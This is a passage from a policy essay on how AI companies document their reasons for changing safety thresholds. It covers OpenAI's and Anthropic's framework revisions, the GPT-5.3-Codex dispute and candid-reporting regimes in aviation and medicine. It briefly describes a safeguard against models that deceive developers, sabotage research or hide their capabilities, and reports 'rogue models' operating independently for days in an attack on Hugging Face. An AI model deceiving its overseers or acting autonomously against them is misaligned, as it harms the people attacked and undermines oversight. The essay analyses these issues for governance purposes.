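Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the company dropped its threshold purely because of noise or mainly because of the rival. Suppose also that the company would publish the noise explanation, say, 95% of the time if noise was the only reason and 90% of the time if the rival was the main one. After reading the explanation, the auditor should put the chance that noise was the only reason at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, up from 50%, so the explanation is almost no evidence of motive.

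Now suppose the auditor sees the drafts. A remark about the rival's launch might appear in 60% of cases where the launch was the main reason, and in 10% of cases where it wasn't and someone only mentioned it in passing. Finding such a remark raises the chance that the launch was the main reason from 50% to 86%, and finding none lowers it to 31%. These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds as long as both kinds of company would publish much the same thing. A published reason is more informative when the company would rather not give it.

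### OpenAI's 2025 framework revision

OpenAI (2025) announced in February that it would update its Preparedness Framework with what it had learned over the past year. When the new version appeared in April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance for staff.

The new version also dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Another new clause let OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of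 severe harm.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed a change missing from the company's list. In most cases, OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose.

OpenAI wrote competitors into the rule, so readers can safely infer that it was thinking about them, but not that competition explains the other changes. The company may have removed persuasion because it was hard to measure, because other teams already dealt with it, or because a high score would have been inconvenient. It may have left the fine-tuning change off the list to avoid attention, or because somebody thought the change too minor to mention. A changelog of the kind the EU now requires would have had to include that change and the reason for it.

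In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reached the conclusion in their title. Their finding is evidence about the framework's wording but weaker evidence of motive, because companies write loosely both when they want freedom to do as they like and when they don't yet know which safeguards will work.

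### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to holding a model back, or stopping its training, if the safeguards weren't good enough for what the model could do. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's announcement gave several reasons: tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than the company had hoped, and one developer might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

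The first and last of these reasons closely match those in the threshold memo. Anthropic published its reasoning about rivals, which a cautious lawyer would tell the hypothetical manager to discuss only in person. A company gains little by inventing a reason that makes it look worse, so readers can be fairly confident that competition was one of Anthropic's real reasons.

It's still unclear whether the worry was about safety, revenue or both. Anthropic argues that the world is safer if careful developers stay at the frontier, so falling behind would be bad for safety. It would also be bad for revenue. An executive with either concern, or both, could have given TIME the same explanation.

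Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, defended it in a personal post. Karnofsky argued, among other things, that rigid commitments can distort judgment because they put staff under pressure to interpret the rules or the evidence in whatever way lets the company continue. A press office would be less likely to give that reason, since it implies that the old policy might have made the company less honest. The post is good evidence of how one influential person thought, but much weaker evidence of what persuaded the executives and directors who approved the revision, and it doesn't represent the views of colleagues who disagreed.

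Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of Claude when the revision came out, and some people suspected a link. Dated drafts could test that suspicion. If they show that the company had settled on the main changes before the dispute began, the dispute can't have caused them, although it might have affected when Anthropic published.

### Anthropic's securities filing

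Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. The company can meet it by either observing the acceleration or expecting it. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

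The choice of basis doesn't affect whether the threshold applies, but it may matter for other reasons. Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

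A skeptic could say that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid admitting that its current models had already reached the threshold, which would raise the question of when they did. But the company may have disagreed with METR about how to read the evidence, or thought the evidence about current models too uncertain to support a formal finding. Relying on expectations is arguably more cautious, because it brings the threshold into force sooner. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

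The sentence comes from a registration document. A company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in such a document even if it did not intend to mislead them, so lawyers review every line. The sentence is therefore probably accurate, but it is a poor guide to how the company's researchers talked about the question, because they almost certainly did not choose its final wording. An internal note recording which of the two grounds staff first proposed, and when, would be more useful than anything in the filing.

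### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Companies can also change what a rule means in practice without amending it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without a required safeguard. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the dispute was about how to read one clause of the company's Preparedness Framework.

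The disputed safeguard is meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do while staff use it widely inside the company. The safeguard does not address misuse by customers. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring this protection for any model with High cyber ability. OpenAI said the protection was necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

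OpenAI had already addressed the point in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report it published on February 5, 2026. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could imply that the safeguard applied regardless of autonomy. It said its "intended meaning" was the narrower one, which it would make more explicit in future versions.

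The date helps OpenAI a little. The company published its reading several days before *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation, so it can't have made up the reading in reply to that article. But the note came out after OpenAI had tested the model and found that it might trigger the safeguard, which is the same point at which the invented company changed its rule.

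Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, objected that OpenAI had declared its framework ambiguous when it could have updated it before the release. Nolan quoted him as finding no ambiguity in the documents. If the framework was the one that SB 53 covers, OpenAI would have had to publish a justification within 30 days of amending the clause. By calling the change a clarification, it could take the view that it didn't have to, though it did give a brief explanation in the note.

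The system card also shows OpenAI treating uncertainty in two different ways. The company had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber abilities were High, but it assumed they were because it could not rule this out. It could test autonomy only indirectly, but it did not apply the safeguard because it had no evidence yet that the model had the necessary autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber abilities, it might have had to apply the safeguard under either reading of the clause.

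The card's evidence on autonomy was mixed. In tests on simulated computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center observed that the model was still making new findings after tens of hours. But when the security firm Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from errors, the model solved none of them.

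OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it checked the activity only afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate protection against the risks of internal use, which is a candid admission about a safeguard the company says it didn't need. It also means the dispute over the clause was about real protection, since OpenAI could not say it had met the stricter reading anyway.

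### What a drafting record could have settled

OpenAI's claim about the clause's "intended meaning" concerns what a few people thought when they wrote it, no later than April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is public, but its drafts and the comments on them are not. A remark in them such as "this only matters if the model can also act alone for days" would strongly support the company, because nobody could have known in April 2025 how GPT-5.3-Codex would score. If they instead showed that someone proposed limiting the safeguard to autonomous models and the others rejected the limit, the note in the system card would be very hard to defend.

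The drafts might also show that nobody had thought about it. People often write rules before they have a case to apply them to, and discover the gaps later. If that happened here, "intended meaning" would be the wrong phrase, because OpenAI would have been making a new decision in early 2026. That decision might still have been sensible, but the company would have needed to defend it as a new one.

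The company's messages from the following winter could show when staff first noticed the ambiguity. If an engineer raised it in October as a drafting problem, before the test results came in, the company looks sincere in adopting the narrower reading. If nobody raised it until the last week before launch, the launch looks like a bigger part of the reason for choosing that reading. Notes from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews such decisions, could show whether its members considered the broader reading and whether any of them preferred it.

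None of this would necessarily decide whether OpenAI broke the law. A judge would probably start with the published words, since the public relied on those and never saw the drafts. The good-faith exception would help OpenAI defend its statements about compliance if they were sincere. But if the clause did require the safeguard, even an honest misreading would be a violation. Only better tests, not the drafts, could show whether the model had long-range autonomy.

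OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The narrower reading offered OpenAI less protection after the July attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models involved had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

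The attack also started an argument about whether the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it, but conceded to Nolan that the phrase was open to dispute, because the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models had reached the level, and pointed to a review that was still under way. The people who wrote the phrase may well have discussed how severe the flaws had to be. If OpenAI kept their comments, it could check whether they had an attack like this one in mind.

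## How have other industries protected candid safety reports?

OpenAI can learn what its drafters really thought from their comments only if the comments are candid, and drafters who expect an opposing lawyer to read them may leave out their doubts. Airlines and hospitals have had this problem for decades. A pilot or a nurse often learns of a danger first, and may keep quiet if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a license. Governments have tried to encourage these reports by restricting how others can use them.

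Protections from other industries could apply to the evaluator's objection to the threshold memo in several ways. Under a confidentiality rule, the evaluator could send it to an outside body that would not reveal who wrote it. Under a bar on evidence, the hospital's lawyers might read the objection but could not show it to a jury. Immunity would stop a regulator from punishing anyone for a mistake that the objection revealed. With a reduced penalty, the regulator would still punish the company for breaking its framework, but less severely because the company had reported itself.

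A use restriction lets people see a record but limits what they can use it for. Each restriction binds only particular parties. For example, a regulator's promise of immunity would not stop a hospital from suing.

### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

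The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened a year later and has since received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

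Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if the pilot reports this to NASA. The report form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, with the names left on the reports. For any other report, they can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions, then stamp it with the date and return it as a receipt without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA after removing the identifying details.

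The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports, and a federal regulation stops it from using them to punish anyone, except over crimes and accidents. The FAA might still learn of the low flight from air traffic control and formally find that the pilot had broken the rules. But it would not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. This leniency does not apply if the incident involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent to fly.

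Pilots therefore have a good reason to report honest mistakes that somebody else may have noticed. But the program protects them only from the FAA. It doesn't stop an airline from dismissing the pilot or a passenger from suing.

The number of reports shows that people use the system, but not how many of them would otherwise have kept quiet. It is also a poor measure of how common each danger is, because pilots choose what to report and, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, under 20% of reports reach the database. Airlines also have a source that doesn't depend on candor. In one voluntary program described in FAA (2022), they analyze flight recorder data and let the agency inspect the trends. The data show that a pilot flew too low whether or not the pilot admits it, but not why the pilot misread the instruction.

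### Crash reports in court

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Under a federal statute, nobody can use any part of a Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages over something the report mentions. This protects an airline or manufacturer that the Board blames, but it also stops a company that the Board clears from showing the report to a jury.

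The bar covers only the Board's report, so the families' lawyers can still obtain maintenance records, question mechanics under oath and hire an engineer to examine the wreckage. Courts have often let them use the investigators' factual findings too, though the law firm Cranfill Sumner says these are the most that courts will admit. A federal court in Washington State was stricter in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the court excluded a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although one side argued that factual information was admissible.

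AOPA, a pilots' association, notes that the Board routinely lets aircraft and engine manufacturers take part in investigations and comment on the final report. Pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over. A manufacturer may therefore enter a lawsuit knowing much more about the crash than the people suing it.

The bar on using the Board's report in damages suits also doesn't apply to criminal cases, so it doesn't help witnesses who fear prosecution. After a gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and three young people died, witnesses refused to cooperate with the Board for fear of incriminating themselves, according to testimony at a U.S. House hearing.

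### Protected analysis in US hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found that preventable medical errors were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. It recommended that hospitals share reports of their mistakes, and warned that fear of lawsuits was discouraging them from doing so. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, as Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. The Act created patient safety organizations, outside bodies that analyze reports from many hospitals and share the lessons with those hospitals.

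Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital's analysis of an error is privileged if the hospital prepares it for a patient safety organization and reports it there. The Act also protects internal deliberations within the system the hospital uses to collect and analyze such reports. With narrow exceptions, patients and regulators cannot obtain this material. But the Act doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original records, or anything the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system.

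Courts have disagreed about whether safety reports are privileged when another law requires them. After Luvetta Goff died from complications during surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital, her estate asked for the incident report that a nurse had written that day. Kentucky requires hospitals to keep such reports. The doctors who had operated argued that the report was privileged because the hospital's staff created all such reports in a computer system that sent them to a patient safety organization every 45 days. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital can't make a required report privileged by putting it in a protected system. The US government agreed with that result in its brief, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

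Kentucky's court returned to the issue in December 2025. Marietta Jones, a patient at a Baptist Health hospital, had fallen and broken a hip. She was in an altered mental state and could not remember the fall, and her medical records did not describe how it happened. The hospital wrote an 8-page incident report that day and later a 40-page root cause analysis, which examined what had gone wrong and how to prevent a recurrence. *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025) held that Jones could have the incident report but no part of the analysis, not even the facts in it. She could look for the same facts in other documents and by questioning the staff.

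In another case, a federal appeals court decided that a privileged file can have a second purpose. Tara Loux, a surgeon, sued BayCare, the Florida hospital group that had fired her over surgical errors, and wanted its files on doctors who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the files because it had not created them solely for a patient safety organization. In *In re: BayCare Medical Group*, Brasher (2024) wrote for the appeals court that the Act contains no such condition. A hospital can use protected files for discipline, training or risk management without losing the privilege, as long as it meets its other legal duties with separate records.

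This protection is much more useful for safety than attorney-client privilege, which a company weakens by circulating a document widely. A hospital can share its protected analysis with the doctors who need it and with outside experts. But if BayCare used favorable parts of its files to defend itself in court, it could lose the privilege for them.

A hospital still can't be sure which rule a court will apply. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of medical errors, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override it. Henry notes in *Hospital incident reports at risk of discovery in Illinois* that an Illinois appeals court rejected that view. Pennsylvania's Superior Court upheld the privilege in July 2025, according to National Law Review. In 2026, a New York appeals court ordered the Bassett hospital network to disclose its reports because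 the network had not proved that a patient safety organization had received and reviewed them. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) points out that the part of the Act Bassett relied on contains no such requirement.

### England's safe space

England has a national investigator for dangerous incidents in health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. The *Health and Care Act 2022* lets its staff enter hospitals, seize documents and order people to answer questions. Witnesses can refuse if the answer might incriminate them, but knowingly giving false information is an offense.

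In return, the investigators must keep what they learn secret, and those who knowingly or recklessly reveal it can face a criminal fine. Their reports may not assign blame, and may not name the people involved without their consent. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators cannot use the reports as evidence unless the High Court allows it. The court can allow this only if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh any harm from discouraging future witnesses or slowing improvements in patient safety.

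A similar test applies to the underlying interviews and documents. Under a separate schedule to the *Health and Care Act 2022*, the investigators can also warn somebody about a serious and continuing danger without going to court, but they may disclose only as much as that person needs to deal with it. The government first planned to give coroners access to the protected material too, but the Medical Defence Union, which represents doctors, campaigned against this, according to its *MDU Journal*. Coroners did not get a special exception.

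A promise of confidentiality is weaker without such a statute. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) described a case in which a court ordered disclosure of evidence that midwives had given to a maternity investigation that the legal safe space did not cover.

In 2025 the government decided to merge the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and prosecutes hospitals. The government promised to keep the safe space by forbidding the investigators to share protected material with the rest of the Commission. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), the Commission objected, telling a parliamentary committee that its regulators might ask the High Court for access to a report while its investigators argued for keeping the report secret.

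Patient safety managers also doubted that staff would trust the arrangement. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that the government abandoned the merger in October 2026. Nobody had measured whether staff would have said less, but the FAA reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s when it handed its reports to NASA.

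### Why US courts rejected a general privilege

These protections came mostly from legislators and regulators. Companies have also asked US judges to create a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let any organization keep frank reviews of its own conduct confidential. If judges had agreed, the threshold memo might not need a special law to protect it.

The idea of legally protecting candid internal reviews goes back to a malpractice suit over the death of Frank Bredice, a hospital patient. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.*, Judge Corcoran (1970) refused to order the hospital to produce the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed the death. He reasoned that doctors could not criticize one another constructively if their comments might later support a malpractice claim. The privilege was qualified, so a patient could overcome it by showing an exceptional need. Most states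 have since passed laws protecting doctors' reviews of one another's work, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

The US Supreme Court was less sympathetic in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Rosalie Tung, a business professor, had accused the university of discrimination after it denied her tenure, and the federal agency investigating her complaint wanted the confidential reviews of her work. The university argued that disclosure would make reviewers less candid, but the justices unanimously refused to create a privilege. They noted that Congress had not included one in the discrimination law, and they thought the predicted harm was speculative. They reasoned that some reviewers might be less frank, but others might support their opinions with more specific examples. Researchers later found both kinds of change among newer members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate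 committee.

Two years later, a federal appeals court considered routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises*. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, had slipped on the deck and injured his back. He blamed oil from leaking mooring equipment and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced only heavily redacted excerpts, and a jury found that it had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company to hand over the minutes (Hall, 1992).

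Hall thought companies would keep reviewing safety without a privilege, because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Hall noted in the opinion that carmakers still did such reviews after the Pinto case. The minutes could also show what the company knew and whether it usually fixed hazards promptly. Without such evidence, it would be almost impossible to prove malice in many product cases. Hall was more willing to protect an investigation after an accident, when people have a particular lawsuit to fear.

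The argument that companies will keep holding reviews is convincing, but it doesn't show that people will write candidly in them. GM's engineers kept meeting about safety for years while many took no notes. Still, Hall had no evidence that the ship's committee would have been less candid without a privilege, and extending one to every internal review would have kept a lot of evidence from injured people.

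Other courts have been similarly cautious. In 2001, in an obstetrician's lawsuit, another federal appeals court declined to recognize a privilege even for doctors' peer reviews. The threshold memo would have little chance of protection in a federal court that followed *Dowling*, because it is a routine review written before any accident.

### Environmental self-audits

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law. An EPA penalty usually has one part that takes away what the company gained from the violation and another that reflects how serious it was. A company that finds the violation through a regular audit and meets the other conditions can avoid the second part. If it finds the violation some other way, it can still have that part reduced by 75%. The company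 must normally report the violation within 21 days of finding it, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Many states have gone further and made environmental audits privileged or given immunity to companies that disclose violations.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. Companies may have been hiding their worst violations, or their audits may simply have been better at finding missing forms. Either way, a large number of disclosures does not prove that a program is revealing serious dangers.

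Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if their state offered immunity for disclosed violations. The first result matters for anyone designing a similar program, because companies have less reason to confess if they do not expect to be caught.

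Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) examined whether companies improved after disclosing violations. Facilities that reported themselves and promised to keep checking for violations later complied better and polluted less than others. Regulators also moved inspections away from them, which the results suggest was reasonable. But the facilities chose whether to disclose, so some may have been planning to improve anyway.

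These studies are the best evidence here that legal protection changes what companies report, but they are about disclosures to a regulator. They don't show that engineers wrote more honestly to one another once their audits were privileged.

### What victims lose

Patients and their lawyers often object that these protections hide wrongdoing. The English law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* describes a client who wanted the national investigator's documents and arguably had a right to them before Parliament passed the new law. It calls that law a "cloak of secrecy" that keeps the material even from the patient concerned.

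Defenders reply that patients can get the underlying facts elsewhere. In England, the safe space covers what the investigator holds, so a patient can still ask the hospital for its own records. Jones could obtain the incident report and question the caregiver who was there when she fell. If the hospital had never analyzed the fall, Jones would still have had no analysis to read, and other patients might have been more likely to fall the same way.

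The reply is good when the dispute is about an event, but much weaker when it is about a reason. If a law protected the whole threshold memo, the hospital in the invented example could still get both test scores elsewhere, but perhaps no other document would mention the rival's launch. The manager might have forgotten the launch, or have a strong interest in claiming to have forgotten it. Protecting the memo would therefore take more away from the hospital than protecting the root cause analysis took away from Jones.

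### Would the same protections work for AI?

Removing names works well in aviation because there are so many pilots. If 500,000 people could have written a report and its details fit one in a thousand of them, 500 possible authors remain. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Readers would immediately recognize OpenAI in a report of the attack on Hugging Face, even with the company's name removed. A confidentiality rule for AI would therefore need to limit who can read the reports.

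AI developers make the kind of mistakes that NASA's system handles well, such as the training errors that Google and Anthropic disclosed involving their models' written reasoning. People can learn from a configuration error without blaming an engineer, and other developers could check their own systems for it. If another developer had made the same error earlier, a warning might have prevented the later one, just as a warning from United might have saved the TWA crew.

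The threshold memo is harder to fit into such a system. The managers dropped the 20% limit deliberately, partly to avoid missing a launch, and the FAA gives no leniency for deliberate violations. Unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude, a developer can make a lot of money by releasing a model early. If a report gave the company full immunity, the company could knowingly take the risk, report it afterward and keep the profit.

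The EPA's policy deals with that problem by letting the agency recover what the company gained. Suppose a developer makes $20 million by releasing a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, and the usual penalty is that gain plus $10 million. With an EPA-style discount, a developer that reported itself would pay $20 million instead of $30 million, so it would have a reason to report but would make nothing from the violation.

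This would not work under California's SB 53. After paying the $1 million maximum for a single violation, the company would still have $19 million. Waiving the fine would do little to encourage a large developer to confess, because it would fear private lawsuits more, and the waiver would not affect those.

### Proposals for AI incident reports

SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The usual deadline under New York's RAISE Act will be 72 hours. SB 53 exempts reports made under it from public records requests, so a journalist can't use one to get the state's copy. But the exemption doesn't stop the attorney general from investigating what a report reveals, or the hospital from requesting the company's copy in a lawsuit.

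In 2025 researchers and legislators also proposed protections for other people who report problems. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers should promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. They also proposed standard report forms and a shared system for warning all the developers a flaw might affect. A bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI companies' employees from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses or violations of the law. Neither the promise nor the bill would keep a company's reports out of a lawsuit against it.

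In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. Among other things, they considered whether a regulator should receive the reports and whether people should be able to report anonymously. Aviation's experience favors sending voluntary reports to someone who cannot punish the reporter, though a regulator could still collect legally required reports.

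In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could spread a warning quickly, but a private agreement doesn't create a legal privilege. The hospital's lawyers could still ask for whatever the company had told its rivals, and the company's lawyers know this when they decide what it can share.

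The evaluator's objection would probably not qualify as an incident report in California. The law's definition covers events such as deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, not dropping a threshold before a release. The company might have to report only after the model had contributed to a disaster, when its managers would have the most reason to be careful about what they wrote.

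## Which record-keeping designs keep written reasons honest?

Incident-reporting laws are unlikely to require a company to submit the threshold memo before something goes wrong, so the company has to decide for itself how to record its reasons. A good record-keeping design does five things.

The design should capture the real reasons and any dissent, in this case the rival's launch and the evaluator's objection. It should prevent anyone from improving them after an attack. The record should reach somebody who can challenge the decision while the company can still change it. Staff should be willing to keep writing honestly even though they know a court might order the company to hand the record over. The design should also leave injured people a remedy, so that the hospital can still prove its case. A record that no court could obtain might be the frankest, but it would deprive the hospital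 of evidence.

### The threshold memo in three versions

Here is roughly what the manager would write to a trusted colleague:

> We're dropping the 20% limit and asking a panel instead. The model scored 24%, then 18%, but we can learn almost nothing from those scores with only 50 tasks. A better test would take two months. A rival will launch a comparable model before then, and the board will be furious if we lose to them again. If not for that, I'd wait. The evaluator who ran the test says we're changing the rule because we didn't like the score, which is partly fair.

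A nervous lawyer might cut it to this:

> An expert panel has replaced the 20% limit. The panel has reviewed the evidence and cleared the model for release.

The company could defend a third version without hiding anything that affected the decision:

> March 1. For this release only, an expert panel's judgment replaces the 20% limit on hacking tasks. We made this change after seeing the model's scores of 12 and 9 out of 50. The true rate could be on either side of 20%. The panel read the full evaluation report and cleared the model, and its reasons are attached. A 500-task test would take two months, and a rival will launch a comparable model before then. Without that launch we would probably have waited. We considered releasing only to vetted customers, but vetting them would take just as long. Instead we will monitor for hacking requests and block the accounts behind them. The evaluator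 who ran the test objects, correctly, that we are changing a rule the model had just broken. The panel's clearance therefore expires on June 1, and the head of testing must deliver the 500-task test by then. If the model solves 118 or more of the 500 tasks, we will restrict it until the safeguards are ready.

| What a reader would learn | Candid | Sparse | Defensible but honest |
|---|---|---|---|
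| Both test scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Management saw the scores before changing the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| The test is noisy | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rival's launch mattered | Yes | No | Yes, as the cost of waiting |
| The company would otherwise have waited | Yes | No | Yes |
| The manager feared the board's anger | Yes | No | No |
| The evaluator objected | Yes, with no real answer | No | Yes, with a reply |
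| Which other options management considered | Delay only | No | Yes |
| What would make the company change its mind | No | No | Yes |

The third version does leave out one motive, the manager's fear of the board. That omission matters to anyone trying to understand the manager, but the next release team mainly needs to know that the launch changed the decision. They can learn that from "we would probably have waited", which is also the sentence a lawyer will most want to delete.

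The figure of 118 is 23.6% of 500, about two standard errors above the limit. The evaluator might want a stricter figure. Whatever the figure, the company has to choose it before the new test, because otherwise management could call the new score noisy too.

The expiry date makes this version risky. In the earlier timeline, the company learns of the attack on June 10, so the hospital's lawyers would immediately ask for the results of the June 1 test. A company that doesn't intend to run the test would be better off not promising it.

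Writing the memo before anyone knows the outcome also helps a jury see the decision as it looked at the time. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged the question before any flood, 24% thought the precaution was worth the money, while 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent to go without it. Both groups had the same information about the odds, so a dated memo won't eliminate hindsight bias, but a company without one has to ask jurors to imagine the odds from scratch.

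If the manager sends the legal question to the general counsel in a separate message, the manager may be tempted to mention the rival only there. A rule can prevent this by requiring the memo to include anything that would have changed the decision, even if the lawyer also needs to know it.

### Signed dissent with a required reply

The evaluator writes the objection in their own words and signs it. Someone with the power to stop the release must answer in writing before the release goes ahead. The answer can reject the objection, but it must explain why. Both texts stay attached to the memo, and the evaluator can add a line saying whether the answer addressed the objection.

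An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a panel to examine it, and the employee can suggest a member. A senior official then has to decide the matter in writing, and the employee can appeal.

A dissent log gives evaluators a reason to write down their objections, which a template alone can't do, but signing an objection can end a career. An anonymous channel, which SB 53 already requires large developers to run for reporting serious dangers, is safer. It protects an evaluator less when the objection is about sample size, because only two or three people at the company could have made that argument.

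Outsiders will also want to read the log. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. It fell the next month. When a House committee subpoenaed the cable in 2023, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. The department eventually let the committee's members read the cable with the signers' names blacked out. A similar arrangement seems about right for an AI developer. The hospital needs to know what the evaluator warned about but may not need the evaluator's name at first. A judge could still order the company to reveal the name so that the lawyers can question the evaluator.

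### Sealing the memo with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing "24%" to "18%" in the memo would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second memo with the same hash as the original.

When the manager finishes the memo on March 1, the company's software calculates its hash. The company sends the hash, but not the memo, to an outsider who records the date. Three years later, anyone with a copy of the memo can recalculate the hash. If it matches the one the outsider received, the memo existed on March 1 and nobody has changed it since. US federal evidence rules have allowed parties to authenticate copies of electronic files this way since 2017.

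An outsider should hold a copy of the hash, because a company that keeps the only record can replace the hash along with the memo. If the memo is as short as the sparse version, someone could guess the wording and test each guess against the hash, so the software should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A manager could also seal two memos, one that names the rival and one that doesn't, and later produce whichever is more convenient. To prevent this, the outsider can keep a numbered log with one entry per decision, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Nobody can then add or remove a memo without changing every later entry.

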